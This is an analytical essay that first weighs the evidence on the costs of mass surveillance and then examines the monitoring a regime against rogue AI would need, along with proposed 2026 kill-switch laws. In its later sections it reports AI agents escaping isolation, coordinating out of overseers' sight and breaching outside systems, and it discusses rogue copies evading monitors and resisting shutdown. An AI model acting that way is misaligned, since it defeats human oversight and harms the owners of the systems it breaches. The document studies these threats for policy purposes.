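Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared areas with more and fewer informers. The Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the state, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so they compared places on either side of internal administrative borders. The people and local economies there were similar, but the Stasi's regional offices had recruited at different rates. They combined this with an instrumental variable, a method that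 uses only the differences in informer numbers that came from how the Stasi organised itself rather than from local conditions.

Where the Stasi had more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less, and the difference persisted long after reunification in 1990. Incomes were lower too. An earlier version of this research, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), reports less social activity, fewer self-employed people, higher unemployment and more people moving away through the 1990s and 2000s. Another, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), also reports fewer patents per person, after allowing for lasting differences between counties.

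The border comparison relies on nothing else important changing at the border, but East German districts were responsible for much more than running informers. Migration also complicates the result. If enterprising and trusting people were the most likely to leave, those who stayed would look less trusting even if the Stasi had not made anyone less trusting. Losing the people who left would still be a harm caused by the surveillance, though a different one.

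For democracies, the East German results are best read as a rough upper bound on the harm. The Stasi served a state without free elections, independent courts or a free press, and it punished people for their opinions. Someone whose telephone records are in an NSA database faces far less risk and has no reason to suspect friends of supplying them. The bound is rough because the study compares heavily watched places with less heavily watched ones, so it misses any damage the Stasi did equally everywhere. The study also concerns whole communities, and a democracy can use informers intensively against a small minority while leaving most people alone.

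### Muslims in New York

After September 2001, the New York police ran a Demographics Unit, a team of plainclothes officers who mapped Muslim life in and around the city. The Associated Press began publishing internal documents about the unit in August 2011. The officers visited cafés, bookshops and mosques, noted the owners' ethnic background and wrote down what customers said about the news. Separate informers reported on sermons, and an undercover officer went on a rafting trip with Muslim students and recorded how often they prayed.

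In June 2012 Thomas Galati, the head of the department's intelligence division, testified under oath in a long-running case about police surveillance of political activity. He said that no conversation recorded by the unit had led to a terrorism investigation since he took charge in 2006, and that he knew of none that had before then. The department closed the unit in 2014.

Galati's testimony covered only one unit, not the informers and undercover officers elsewhere in the division. The police also argued that the maps were never mainly for generating leads. If they learned that a bomber from a particular country was coming, the maps would show where he might look for a room or a job. That is a coherent purpose, but by Galati's account no such case had justified the work in six years.

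The evidence of harm is mostly testimony. *Mapping Muslims* (2013), by researchers at the City University of New York's law school and two civil-rights groups, drew on interviews with 57 American Muslims. Interviewees described avoiding mosques, political conversation and newcomers who might be informers, and some student groups banned political discussion. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the study cannot show how common this was. It describes a kind of damage that page views cannot measure and that resembles the loss of trust in East Germany.

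A group of New Jersey Muslims sued, including a soldier who had cut back his mosque visits because he feared for his security clearance. A judge dismissed the case in 2014, partly because he attributed any injury to the Associated Press's publication of the documents. An appeals court reversed the dismissal in 2015 and held that being singled out for one's religion is an injury in itself. The city settled in 2018.

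### Stops without suspicion in Britain

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let a senior police officer designate an area in which constables could stop and search anyone for articles connected with terrorism, without suspecting the person of anything. The officer only had to consider the designation "expedient" for preventing terrorism. An authorisation lasted up to 28 days, but from 2001 police continuously renewed the one covering all of Greater London.

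In September 2003, near an arms fair in east London, police used section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which allowed searches without reasonable suspicion, to search Kevin Gillan, a student on his way to a protest, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist who had come to film it. They found nothing on either of them. The British courts upheld the searches, but in *Gillan and Quinton v. United Kingdom*, decided in January 2010, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that they had violated the right to private life. Senior officers could authorise the power in an area if they considered it "expedient" for preventing terrorism, which the judges thought too low a standard, and a constable could then search someone on a hunch. The judges also noted that recorded searches had risen from about 33,000 in 2004/05 to 117,000 in 2007/08, and that black and Asian people were disproportionately affected.

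Police in Great Britain made 101,248 of these stops in 2009/10. The stops led to 506 arrests, about one in 200, and none was for a terrorism offence. Very few would be expected given the base-rate problem, and zero in about 100,000 stops suggests that the true rate was probably below one in 34,000. Police said the stops were meant to deter and disrupt attackers, who might stay away if they could not predict a search. Arrest figures cannot disprove that. But the government suspended the power in July 2010 and later replaced it with one that requires reasonable suspicion that an attack will take place. Police did not use the new power until September 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a London Underground train.

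### Errors in American watchlists

A mistaken entry on a watchlist can affect someone for years. The main American list of known or suspected terrorists had about 1.2 million names in 2017, including about 4,600 American citizens and permanent residents. The No Fly List, which is part of it, bars people from boarding aircraft.

In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general tested 105 watchlist records that officials had already checked for quality, and found errors or inconsistencies in 38 per cent. A 2009 audit found that the FBI had been late in removing people from the watchlist in 72 per cent of the closed cases reviewed. The FBI had also failed to list suspects in 15 per cent of the terrorism investigations sampled, so poor record-keeping weakened security as well as harming innocent people.

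In January 2005, police handcuffed and detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, at San Francisco airport because an FBI agent had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put her on the No Fly List. The government later conceded that she was not a threat, but it fought her lawsuit for years, and she could not return to the United States even for the trial. In 2014, a judge ordered the government to correct its records.

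Getting off the No Fly List was hard partly because the government would not confirm whether a person was on it. A federal judge in Oregon ruled in 2014 that this secrecy denied travellers a fair process. Americans who cannot fly can now learn whether they are on the list and sometimes receive a summary of the reasons, though officials may withhold classified evidence. The government has also removed people from the list while they were suing and then argued that the courts had nothing left to decide. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in the case of Yonas Fikre, who said that FBI agents had offered to take him off the list if he became an informer.

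### Public support and the cost of an attack

Many people accept these harms. In a Pew Research Center poll in June 2013, 56 per cent of Americans called the tracking of telephone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. As people learned more, opinion changed, and by January 2014 a majority disapproved. Support for the police was steadier in New York. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2012, after months of critical coverage, 58 per cent of the city's voters thought the police had treated Muslims appropriately and 29 per cent disagreed. Majority support is a reason for a legislature to keep a power, but most of the people polled were not Muslims and did not suffer the harm.

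Defenders can also point out that terrorism destroys the liberty of the people it kills and changes how others live. After September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. The minority that surveillance burdens most may also suffer from the reaction to an attack. The FBI recorded 28 anti-Muslim hate crimes in 2000 and 481 in 2001. Since legislatures tend to grant new powers after an attack, preventing one may also spare everybody some later restrictions.

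This argument is persuasive for measures that prevent attacks. There is a reasonable case that Section 702 does, but a much weaker one for the Demographics Unit and the section 44 stops. Without some evidence that these two measures saved lives, nobody can weigh lives saved against the harm they did.

### Why small harms go uncounted

The way legislatures take evidence favours concentrated gains over scattered losses. Suppose that a power does each of ten million people harm equivalent to losing one pound a year, and makes the public safer by an amount worth five million pounds a year. It does twice as much harm as good, but nobody will write to a member of Parliament about one pound. The agency that uses the power has staff to argue for it and can describe a particular plot. The evidence against the power consists of millions of small changes in behaviour, many of which people would not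 remember making.

Courts do little to correct this. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's monitoring of civilians because a "subjective 'chill'" was not a sufficient injury. Penney hoped his figures would help meet this objection. But a fall in total readership does not show which particular readers stayed away, and a court normally wants a plaintiff who can show that.

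When harm falls mainly on a small group, the average harm per citizen can be tiny even if some people suffer badly. Muslims made up less than a tenth of New York City's population, so a citywide average would have hidden most of the harm done to them.

Because British police had to record each section 44 search, critics could show that 101,248 stops had produced no terrorism arrests, and ministers could not cite an equally significant success in response. Congress still has no comparable count of the Americans whose communications are collected under Section 702.

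## What a system for suppressing rogue AI would have to watch

A system for suppressing rogue AI would monitor machines and, in doing so, collect information about the people who own or rent them. The best guides to what it would need are recent technical surveys, although these mostly address a different task, checking whether companies and states obey limits on training powerful models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures in a similar way. Its three authors work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt.

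Suppression needs five functions, and each one exposes something about lawful users.

| Function | What someone observes | Who observes it | What it reveals about lawful users | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know where capable chips are | Sales records, chip counts, signals from the chip | Manufacturers, inspectors, export authorities | How much computing an owner has, and where | Records and inspections ready; secure on-chip checks years away |
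| Know who rents them | Identity, ownership, purpose, hours of use | Cloud firms | Who is behind each account and how heavily they use it | Feasible within one firm; pooling between firms is harder |
| Recognise a rogue workload | Power use, network activity, chip activity, sometimes code | Cloud firms, auditors | What kind of work a customer does, or the work itself | Tested for training, not for rogue copies |
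| Spot copies moving across networks | Traffic patterns, files and programs on machines | Network operators, security firms, governments | Who communicates with whom, and potentially everything on a machine | Ordinary security tools exist; untested against rogue AI |
| Cut copies off | Accounts, licences, machines to disable | Cloud firms, chip makers, governments | Little, but lawful users can lose service | Account suspension in daily use; off-switches in chips years away |

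### Finding the chips

Governments can start from sales records. A chip registry gives each advanced chip an identifier and records who holds it from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A registry is practical because few factories can make such chips. Inspectors can check it by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin inspections immediately if they had access to the buildings. The pair would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect.

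A chip could also help to prove where it is. A server at a known location sends it a coded challenge, the chip answers using a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so there is a limit to how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, and several servers in different places narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than a million dollars over several years. He rates the software version of location tracking as near-term, while Barnett and colleagues put the secure-hardware version in their lowest group, for techniques that lack even a working prototype. Software may be enough when the owner wants to prove compliance, but secure hardware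 has to work even if the owner tampers with the chip.

A registry of data-centre chips would reveal little about anyone's private life. It would show a government how much computing power a company, a university or a newspaper has, which is sensitive mainly for commercial and political reasons. If the registry extended to the graphics cards in gaming computers, it would also record which households own them.

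### Checking who rents them

Many users of advanced chips rent them from cloud firms. These firms already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing and fraud detection. "Know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would add the customer's identity, real owners, key staff and stated purpose. In one version that Ansari describes, the firm adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches set levels, without looking at the customer's code or data.

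To detect rogue AI, a cloud firm would look for accounts with no authorised person behind them. This may help, since models could not reliably get past cloud firms' identity checks, according to the international safety report of February 2026. But each firm sees only its own customers, so a complete picture would require the firms to pool their records or give them to a government.

Barnett and colleagues suggest strong identity or "proof-of-humanity" checks on other services that a rogue AI might use, including online finance and freelancing sites. These checks would cover a large share of internet users. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists' sources and opposition activists, would lose that option unless the checks confirmed only that a customer was human, without recording who they were.

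### Recognising a rogue workload

An honest customer's account can still host a rogue copy if someone has broken into it or the customer's own AI agent has gone rogue, so the monitor needs to know what the chips are doing. The least intrusive method uses outward signs such as power consumption, network activity and how busy the chips are. Classifiers trained on such signs have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But Ansari points out that this result applies to cooperative settings, and that nobody has systematically tested the method on uncooperative customers. Power readings on their own cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and he found no published false-alarm rate for them.

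The larger difficulty is that these classifiers detect training, whereas a rogue copy would spend most of its time running, as lawful customers' models do. If the escaped model resembled one that thousands of firms used, it could look nearly identical to theirs from outside. Ansari finds no comprehensive framework for governing models while they run. Scher and Thiergart also call this difficult, because the monitor has to know about every copy. Their most promising suggestion is to keep the weights inside a well-guarded data centre and watch it closely, which does not help once a copy is outside.

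Looking inside the machine would give a clearer answer. Leading chips already contain counters that record operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed these to find faults, and the owner's software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that developing secure mechanisms on the chip would take 18 months to four years, with another four years needed for enough of the world's chips to have them. A monitor that could read memory might recognise a known model from its weights, but it could also read whatever a lawful customer was processing, such as a hospital's patient records or a law firm's documents.

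### Copies on networks and private machines

None of Ansari's 20 mechanisms involves reading traffic on the public internet or searching private machines. He was not writing about such measures, but suppressing a rogue AI would require something like them if copies had spread beyond the large data centres.

A network operator can see when two addresses exchange data and how much, but encryption hides most of the contents. A leading model's weights are a large transfer, but so are company backups, film archives and scientific datasets, so flagging transfers by size alone would catch a lot of ordinary activity. Records of who sent data to whom also expose lawful users, much as the calling records that the NSA once collected in bulk did.

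Companies monitor individual computers with endpoint detection, software that records the programs, files and connections on each machine and alerts security staff to anything suspicious. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes this and other traditional defences as essential but possibly insufficient against an AI that has escaped control. Employers choose to install this software on their own computers, but a suppression regime would have to run it on computers whose owners had not asked for it and have it report to someone else. It would be the most intrusive of these techniques, because a personal computer holds its owner's letters, photographs, financial records and reading history.

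Barnett and colleagues list a few ways to trace rogue copies, including by internet address and with tools that detect AI-written text. Detecting such text in private messages would mean scanning what people write to each other. They accept that tracing copies could prove "effectively impossible", and that the worst case is many copies on consumer hardware or on a network of hijacked computers. They give monitoring or restricting consumer computers a low grade.

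### Cutting copies off

Cloud firms suspend accounts every day, so stopping a copy of a rogue AI on a known account is easy. The methods for stopping copies on other machines are much less mature. One is offline licensing, in which a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence. In a design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1 per cent of its performance, while other designs would stop it completely. Whoever issues the licences could disable computing anywhere in the world. Ansari expects many states to refuse to give that power to anyone else, above all to the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

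Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest affect at most a single facility, the intermediate ones shut down groups of data centres or parts of a network, and the most severe cut off power and production, which he thinks would almost certainly be catastrophic. He notes that the intermediate measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, which may not be true of copies on consumer machines.

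His mildest class of responses to incidents involving a hostile AI includes "enhanced monitoring" and the isolation of individual systems. Placing monitoring there makes sense if responses are ranked by physical disruption, since it doesn't cut power to anything. But continuous monitoring of millions of accounts intrudes on privacy far more than switching off one data centre for a day, and a ranking by intrusion would place it much higher.

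### The smallest machine that can run a copy

How far all five functions must reach depends on the smallest machine that can run a dangerous copy. If a copy needed thousands of chips, the monitor would need to watch only a few large operators. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres. They argue that rules aimed at those chips can leave nearly all other computing alone.

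That argument is stronger for training than for running, which takes only a few chips.

| Smallest machine that matters | Whose machines need watching | What this would require |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of chips | Large AI and cloud companies, some governments | Registry and inspections |
| Eight chips, about one server | Also universities, hospitals, small firms and anyone renting a server | Checks on far more cloud customers and many small sites |
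| One chip or less | Also households with a powerful computer | Limits on sales, or monitoring of private machines |

The boundary also moves as software improves. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a dangerous model needs *n* chips today and that the need falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it is

chips needed = *n* / *r*^*t*

If the need starts at eight chips (*n* = 8) and falls by a factor of three each year (*r* = 3), it drops to 2.7 chips after one year and below one chip after about 1.9 years. By then, a registry that covered every eight-chip server at the start would miss most of the machines with enough chips.

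Threefold is close to a well-known 2024 estimate for training, which found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Estimates for running models suggest a faster fall. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that the number of parameters, or weights, open models needed to reach the same test scores halved about every three and a half months, or fell roughly elevenfold a year. Since parameters take up memory, and memory largely determines how many chips a model needs, performance that required eight chips would require only one in less than a year at that rate. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in 2025 that the price of running a model at a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Prices are weaker evidence about machine size, because they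 also reflect competition, profit margins and cheaper chips.

These rates do not apply directly to a rogue AI, because they describe new, smaller models that match an older model on tests. A small model with the same test score may be worse at long tasks that it must do alone, and an escaped model does not shrink when someone else builds a more efficient one. The rates matter most for a regime that expects new escapes every year, since each generation of equally dangerous models could run on smaller machines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still lists the trend in running costs and the question of which computers would need monitoring after a halt as topics for research.

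Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, but only if the most capable models have not spread and dangerous activities still need a lot of computing. Slowing research that makes models more efficient would help maintain that computing requirement, so they also consider banning some lines of research, tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, and monitoring researchers' computers. Under such a plan, exempting consumer computers would mean watching a small group of people much more closely.

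A regime could instead tolerate the smallest copies, since suppression aims only for a tolerable level of danger, and one copy on a home computer runs slowly and may do little harm. The regime would then have to watch only machines on which a copy can do serious damage, and the smallest of these could be much larger than the smallest machine that can run a copy. This is the best argument for a limited regime, but it fails if many small copies can work together, or if one small copy can do serious harm by breaking into other systems.

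### False alarms among ten million accounts

Rogue copies would presumably be rare among lawful users, so searching for them would raise the same base-rate problem as mass searches for terrorists. Suppose that 100 of a cloud industry's 10 million accounts are running rogue copies, and that a test detects 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the lawful accounts. The test would flag 99 rogue accounts and about 10,000 lawful ones (0.001 × 9,999,900), so about one flagged account in a hundred would be rogue.

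If 100 out of 10 million accounts were rogue, a classifier that was right about 95 per cent of both rogue and lawful accounts would find 95 of the rogue ones and wrongly flag about 500,000 lawful ones. No published test for rogue AI comes close to this accuracy.

The response to a flag matters more than the number of flags. If the system suspends accounts automatically, 10,000 customers lose their service to stop 99 copies, and some of those customers may be running a hospital's booking system or a payroll. If a person reviews each case first, that person will probably have to look at the customer's code or data. At an hour per account, the review would take 10,000 hours, which a large cloud firm could staff. But the regime would have no end date. Repeating the test every week would produce about 520,000 false alarms a year if the errors were independent. If they were not, many of the same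 customers would come under suspicion every week.

A smaller pool makes the test far more useful. Suppose only accounts renting a whole server could run a copy, and there were 50,000 such accounts, including the same 100 rogue ones. The same test would wrongly flag about 50, and two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be rogue. As smaller machines become able to run a copy, the monitor has to watch more people, and each account it flags is less likely to be rogue.

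### Checking compliance without reading the contents

Supporters of hardware monitoring have three replies to the privacy objection. One is that only large clusters need to be monitored. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their proposals to operations that use thousands of chips for several months, so that smaller users are left alone. This limit protects smaller users under rules on training, but a system for suppressing rogue AI could keep it only while small machines cannot run a dangerous copy.

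Another reply is that a chip can report on compliance without revealing the computation it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks that it is running approved low-level software, which then records one agreed fact, such as the number of operations performed or the result of a safety test. The chip signs a short report with its key. An inspector can verify the signature and read the result without seeing the model, the data or the code. Parts of this already exist in commercial chips, because cloud customers want to keep their data from the cloud firm. Ansari thinks it needs more research before governments could rely on it.

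The remaining option is for inspectors to verify a sample of the work. A company logs what its chips did, and inspectors rerun selected parts in a small data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors count those chip-hours as explained. A related design, called FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip to check that the chip is doing what its owner declared. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics to verify a claim without revealing anything else, are still too slow for large training runs.

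Suppressing rogue AI is harder than enforcing a limit on training. For example, a data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can explain 700,000 of them, about 97 per cent, the remaining 20,000 are far too few to train a leading model. But a rogue AI copy running on eight chips all month needs only 5,760, so three copies could run in the unexplained chip-hours. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of chip-hours. Every lawful user would then have to explain almost everything their chips did, even if the explanation was confidential.

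Confidential reports limit what an inspector learns from each check, but not what a future government may require the chip to check for. If the approved software changed, hardware that can confirm that no banned model is running might also be used to confirm the absence of unlicensed encryption programs. Supporters want public designs and approval by several parties for this reason, but those protections depend on institutions as well as engineering.

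### Whether engineering can remove the conflict

Baker and colleagues are the more hopeful side of this dispute. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into chips
- taps on the network connections between chips
- sensors that measure power and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

A RAND working paper that had not gone through peer review found a plausible answer to every practical problem it identified, and concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence. It acknowledges that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attack. It also warns that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

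Ansari is more pessimistic. He holds that the conflicts with privacy and national sovereignty are structural and cannot be resolved by better engineering alone, because every technique that protects privacy weakens verification somewhat. O'Gara and colleagues take a middle position. They think hardware reports could respect companies' legitimate secrets, but that a careless design could give governments "a way to increase surveillance" and suppress lawful activities. Gabriel Kulp of RAND helped write both their report and the one by Baker and colleagues, so the two reports are not fully independent.

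Baker and colleagues disagree with Ansari partly because they have different tasks in mind. Baker and colleagues want to protect models, data and code belonging to large organisations that have agreed to inspection. This mostly means protecting trade and military secrets, and engineering may well solve much of the problem. Suppressing rogue AI would also require finding copies on machines whose owners have declared nothing, perhaps because they do not know a copy is there. Reports from compliant chips cannot establish what is running on those machines. Ansari's view is more convincing for this larger task.

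The conflict is worse in the short run because customer records, inspections and account suspensions are available now, while most of the techniques that would protect privacy need years of work. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about verification partly because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government that had to act quickly would therefore begin with the more intrusive methods. Barnett and colleagues use a similar point to argue for controls before dangerous models exist. They expect that regulation after deployment would need "much more invasive measures" and might still fail.

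### RAND's assessment of drastic global options

If routine suppression failed, a government might consider measures that affect everyone at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines three. Vermeer chose options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened the survival of the government or of humanity.

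The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land (15 million square kilometres) would take about 150. Even then the result would be uncertain, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse and data centres may be better protected than most buildings. The pulses would probably also badly damage the power grid, which people would need in order to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

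Shutting down the internet could be a way to stop copies of a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating, but the internet has no central switch. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and companies run or plan more than 600 undersea cables. The easiest target may be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer doubts that this would stop a capable AI, and it would certainly disrupt payments, emergency services, industrial controls and military communications. At best it would contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

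The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer" AI would search infected systems for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, and less destructive, but he calls them highly speculative. A program strong enough to defeat a rogue AI may need so much independence that its makers could lose control of it too. The defenders would have the advantage of running their program on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power wherever it could.

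Vermeer mainly asks whether such programs would work and stay under control, but they would also be a form of mass search. Both kinds would have to break into computers and keep running there, and many of those computers would belong to people with no connection to the rogue AI. He considers a built-in off-switch for the vermin desirable but optional, partly because the rogue AI might find it and use it to shut them down. Without one, a government's emergency program could remain on private machines after the emergency ended.

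Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat a rogue AI that has spread globally, so prevention is essential and governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. He prefers narrower measures, such as cutting the power to one group of data centres, when the authorities can identify specific targets, but to do that they must already know where the copies are running.

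## Shutdown and monitoring powers proposed for rogue AI

In 2026 legislators in Washington and London drafted shutdown powers that come closer to the narrow measures Vermeer prefers. An American bill would let the government order an AI company to switch off its own system, and a British amendment would let a minister shut down a data centre. Several other laws and proposals, some of them aimed at hackers and foreign spies, could help officials find a rogue system.

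### The incidents behind the bills

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from each other, but they used a message board to exchange 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They gained access to the database behind Hugging Face's live service, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Anthropic then checked its own Claude agents and found that four versions had breached outside organisations' systems. A known company was running the agents in each case, whereas efforts to suppress rogue AI would have to find copies that no one owns.

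Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack. The announcement also cites a case in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking skills.

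The published text of the American bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters were probably not responding to it. British MPs had tabled their amendment by 3 June. The incidents made both proposals more urgent but did not shape their wording. The American bill, as worded, may not cover the Hugging Face attack.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

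Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company has to meet three conditions before the law applies to it:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that contains such a system.
- It offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

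Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or other non-commercial use are exempt. These thresholds confine the duties to a few very large firms, so people with home computers would have no duties.

However, the thresholds could change, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology by rule within 90 days of the law's passage and every year afterwards. The secretary would have to consider the cost to small businesses, the technology's capabilities, how companies release the weights and any other factors the secretary finds relevant. Yearly updates are sensible when smaller machines can do more each year, but they would also let the executive extend the law to smaller firms and cheaper models without another vote in Congress.

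Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the secretary has identified as a risk. This can be a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service", even if no rogue AI is involved, and terms of service typically forbid many things that are legal.

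An emergency order may include any of these actions, so after an incident the government could order a company to suspend named people who may only have broken the company's own rules. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out most such uses. But the bill gives suspended users no appeal, because only the company can ask for reconsideration or go to court. The sponsors' summary does not mention this provision, though it affects individual liberty more directly than anything else in the bill.

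### What would trigger an American order

The secretary, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
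- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The only category that requires any harm is unintended conduct of the lethal or costly kind. The definition of loss of control is especially wide, because its examples include a system that changes "operational rules or safety restrictions" without permission, which ordinary business software may already do. Miller reports in *Cyber security* that when his own firm, HelmGuard, began monitoring its AI agents, it found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and bringing in unapproved outside software. None of it was malicious. Miller has a commercial interest in the subject,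 but his examples are mundane enough to be believable.

If a covered model powered such an agent, a skipped review could arguably count as a loss-of-control scenario. A secretary who wanted to issue an order might then always have an incident to cite. The real limit would be the requirement that the response be proportionate, which is much vaguer than a death toll or a sum of money.

The definition may also fail to cover the case the bill's sponsors cite most, the Hugging Face attack. That attack grew out of a test, and the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors could reply that the bill limits red-teaming to a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company resisting an order could argue that the exclusion still applies. Congress could remove the doubt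 by excluding only events that stay inside the test.

### Orders, penalties and appeals

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the system's weights and activity records, and notify users as far as practicable. The secretary would verify compliance through audits, the system's own data or site visits. A company that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. At the maximum rate, the fines would equal the $500 million revenue threshold in 25 days. Other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day.

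The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, and the bill would not automatically suspend it while the court decides.

The bill sets no maximum length for an order and no procedure for lifting one. The law would have no expiry date. The secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, giving the reasons, the actions and the company's name, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require its publication. Non-public information that companies submitted would be exempt from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. The public might never learn of less visible actions, such as the suspension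 of a few hundred accounts.

There is still a reasonable case for the bill. If the Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down AI models, then without a law written for that purpose, the government may continue to improvise. The bill at least specifies who may order a shutdown and lets the company challenge the order. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, points out in the sponsors' announcement that no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. The requirement to maintain a working off-switch would be useful even if no secretary ever issued an order, and it involves no surveillance of users.

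The bill went to committee when Lieu introduced it. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The British amendment and its definition of an emergency

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled the British proposal as new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services. Eleven Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs supported it. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, supports both NC12 and the American bill, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

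*Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that a data centre makes available to large numbers of people or to essential services. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the use or operation of an AI system had compromised, or helped to compromise, the security or operation of a relevant computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

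This definition is much harder to satisfy than the American trigger, because an AI agent that merely skipped a review would not qualify. But it is broad in other ways. The AI need only have contributed to the problem and need not have acted autonomously, so an attack by human criminals using AI tools could count.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, told his followers that the power would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The wording does not support this claim, because a developer training such a system would not have compromised anyone's network. The minister could not declare an emergency until something had already gone wrong.

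The British power would also affect more bystanders than the American one. An order under Lieu's bill goes to the company that runs the AI, whereas an order to close a data centre would stop the work of every customer there, most of whom would have nothing to do with the AI.

### Duties that apply without an emergency

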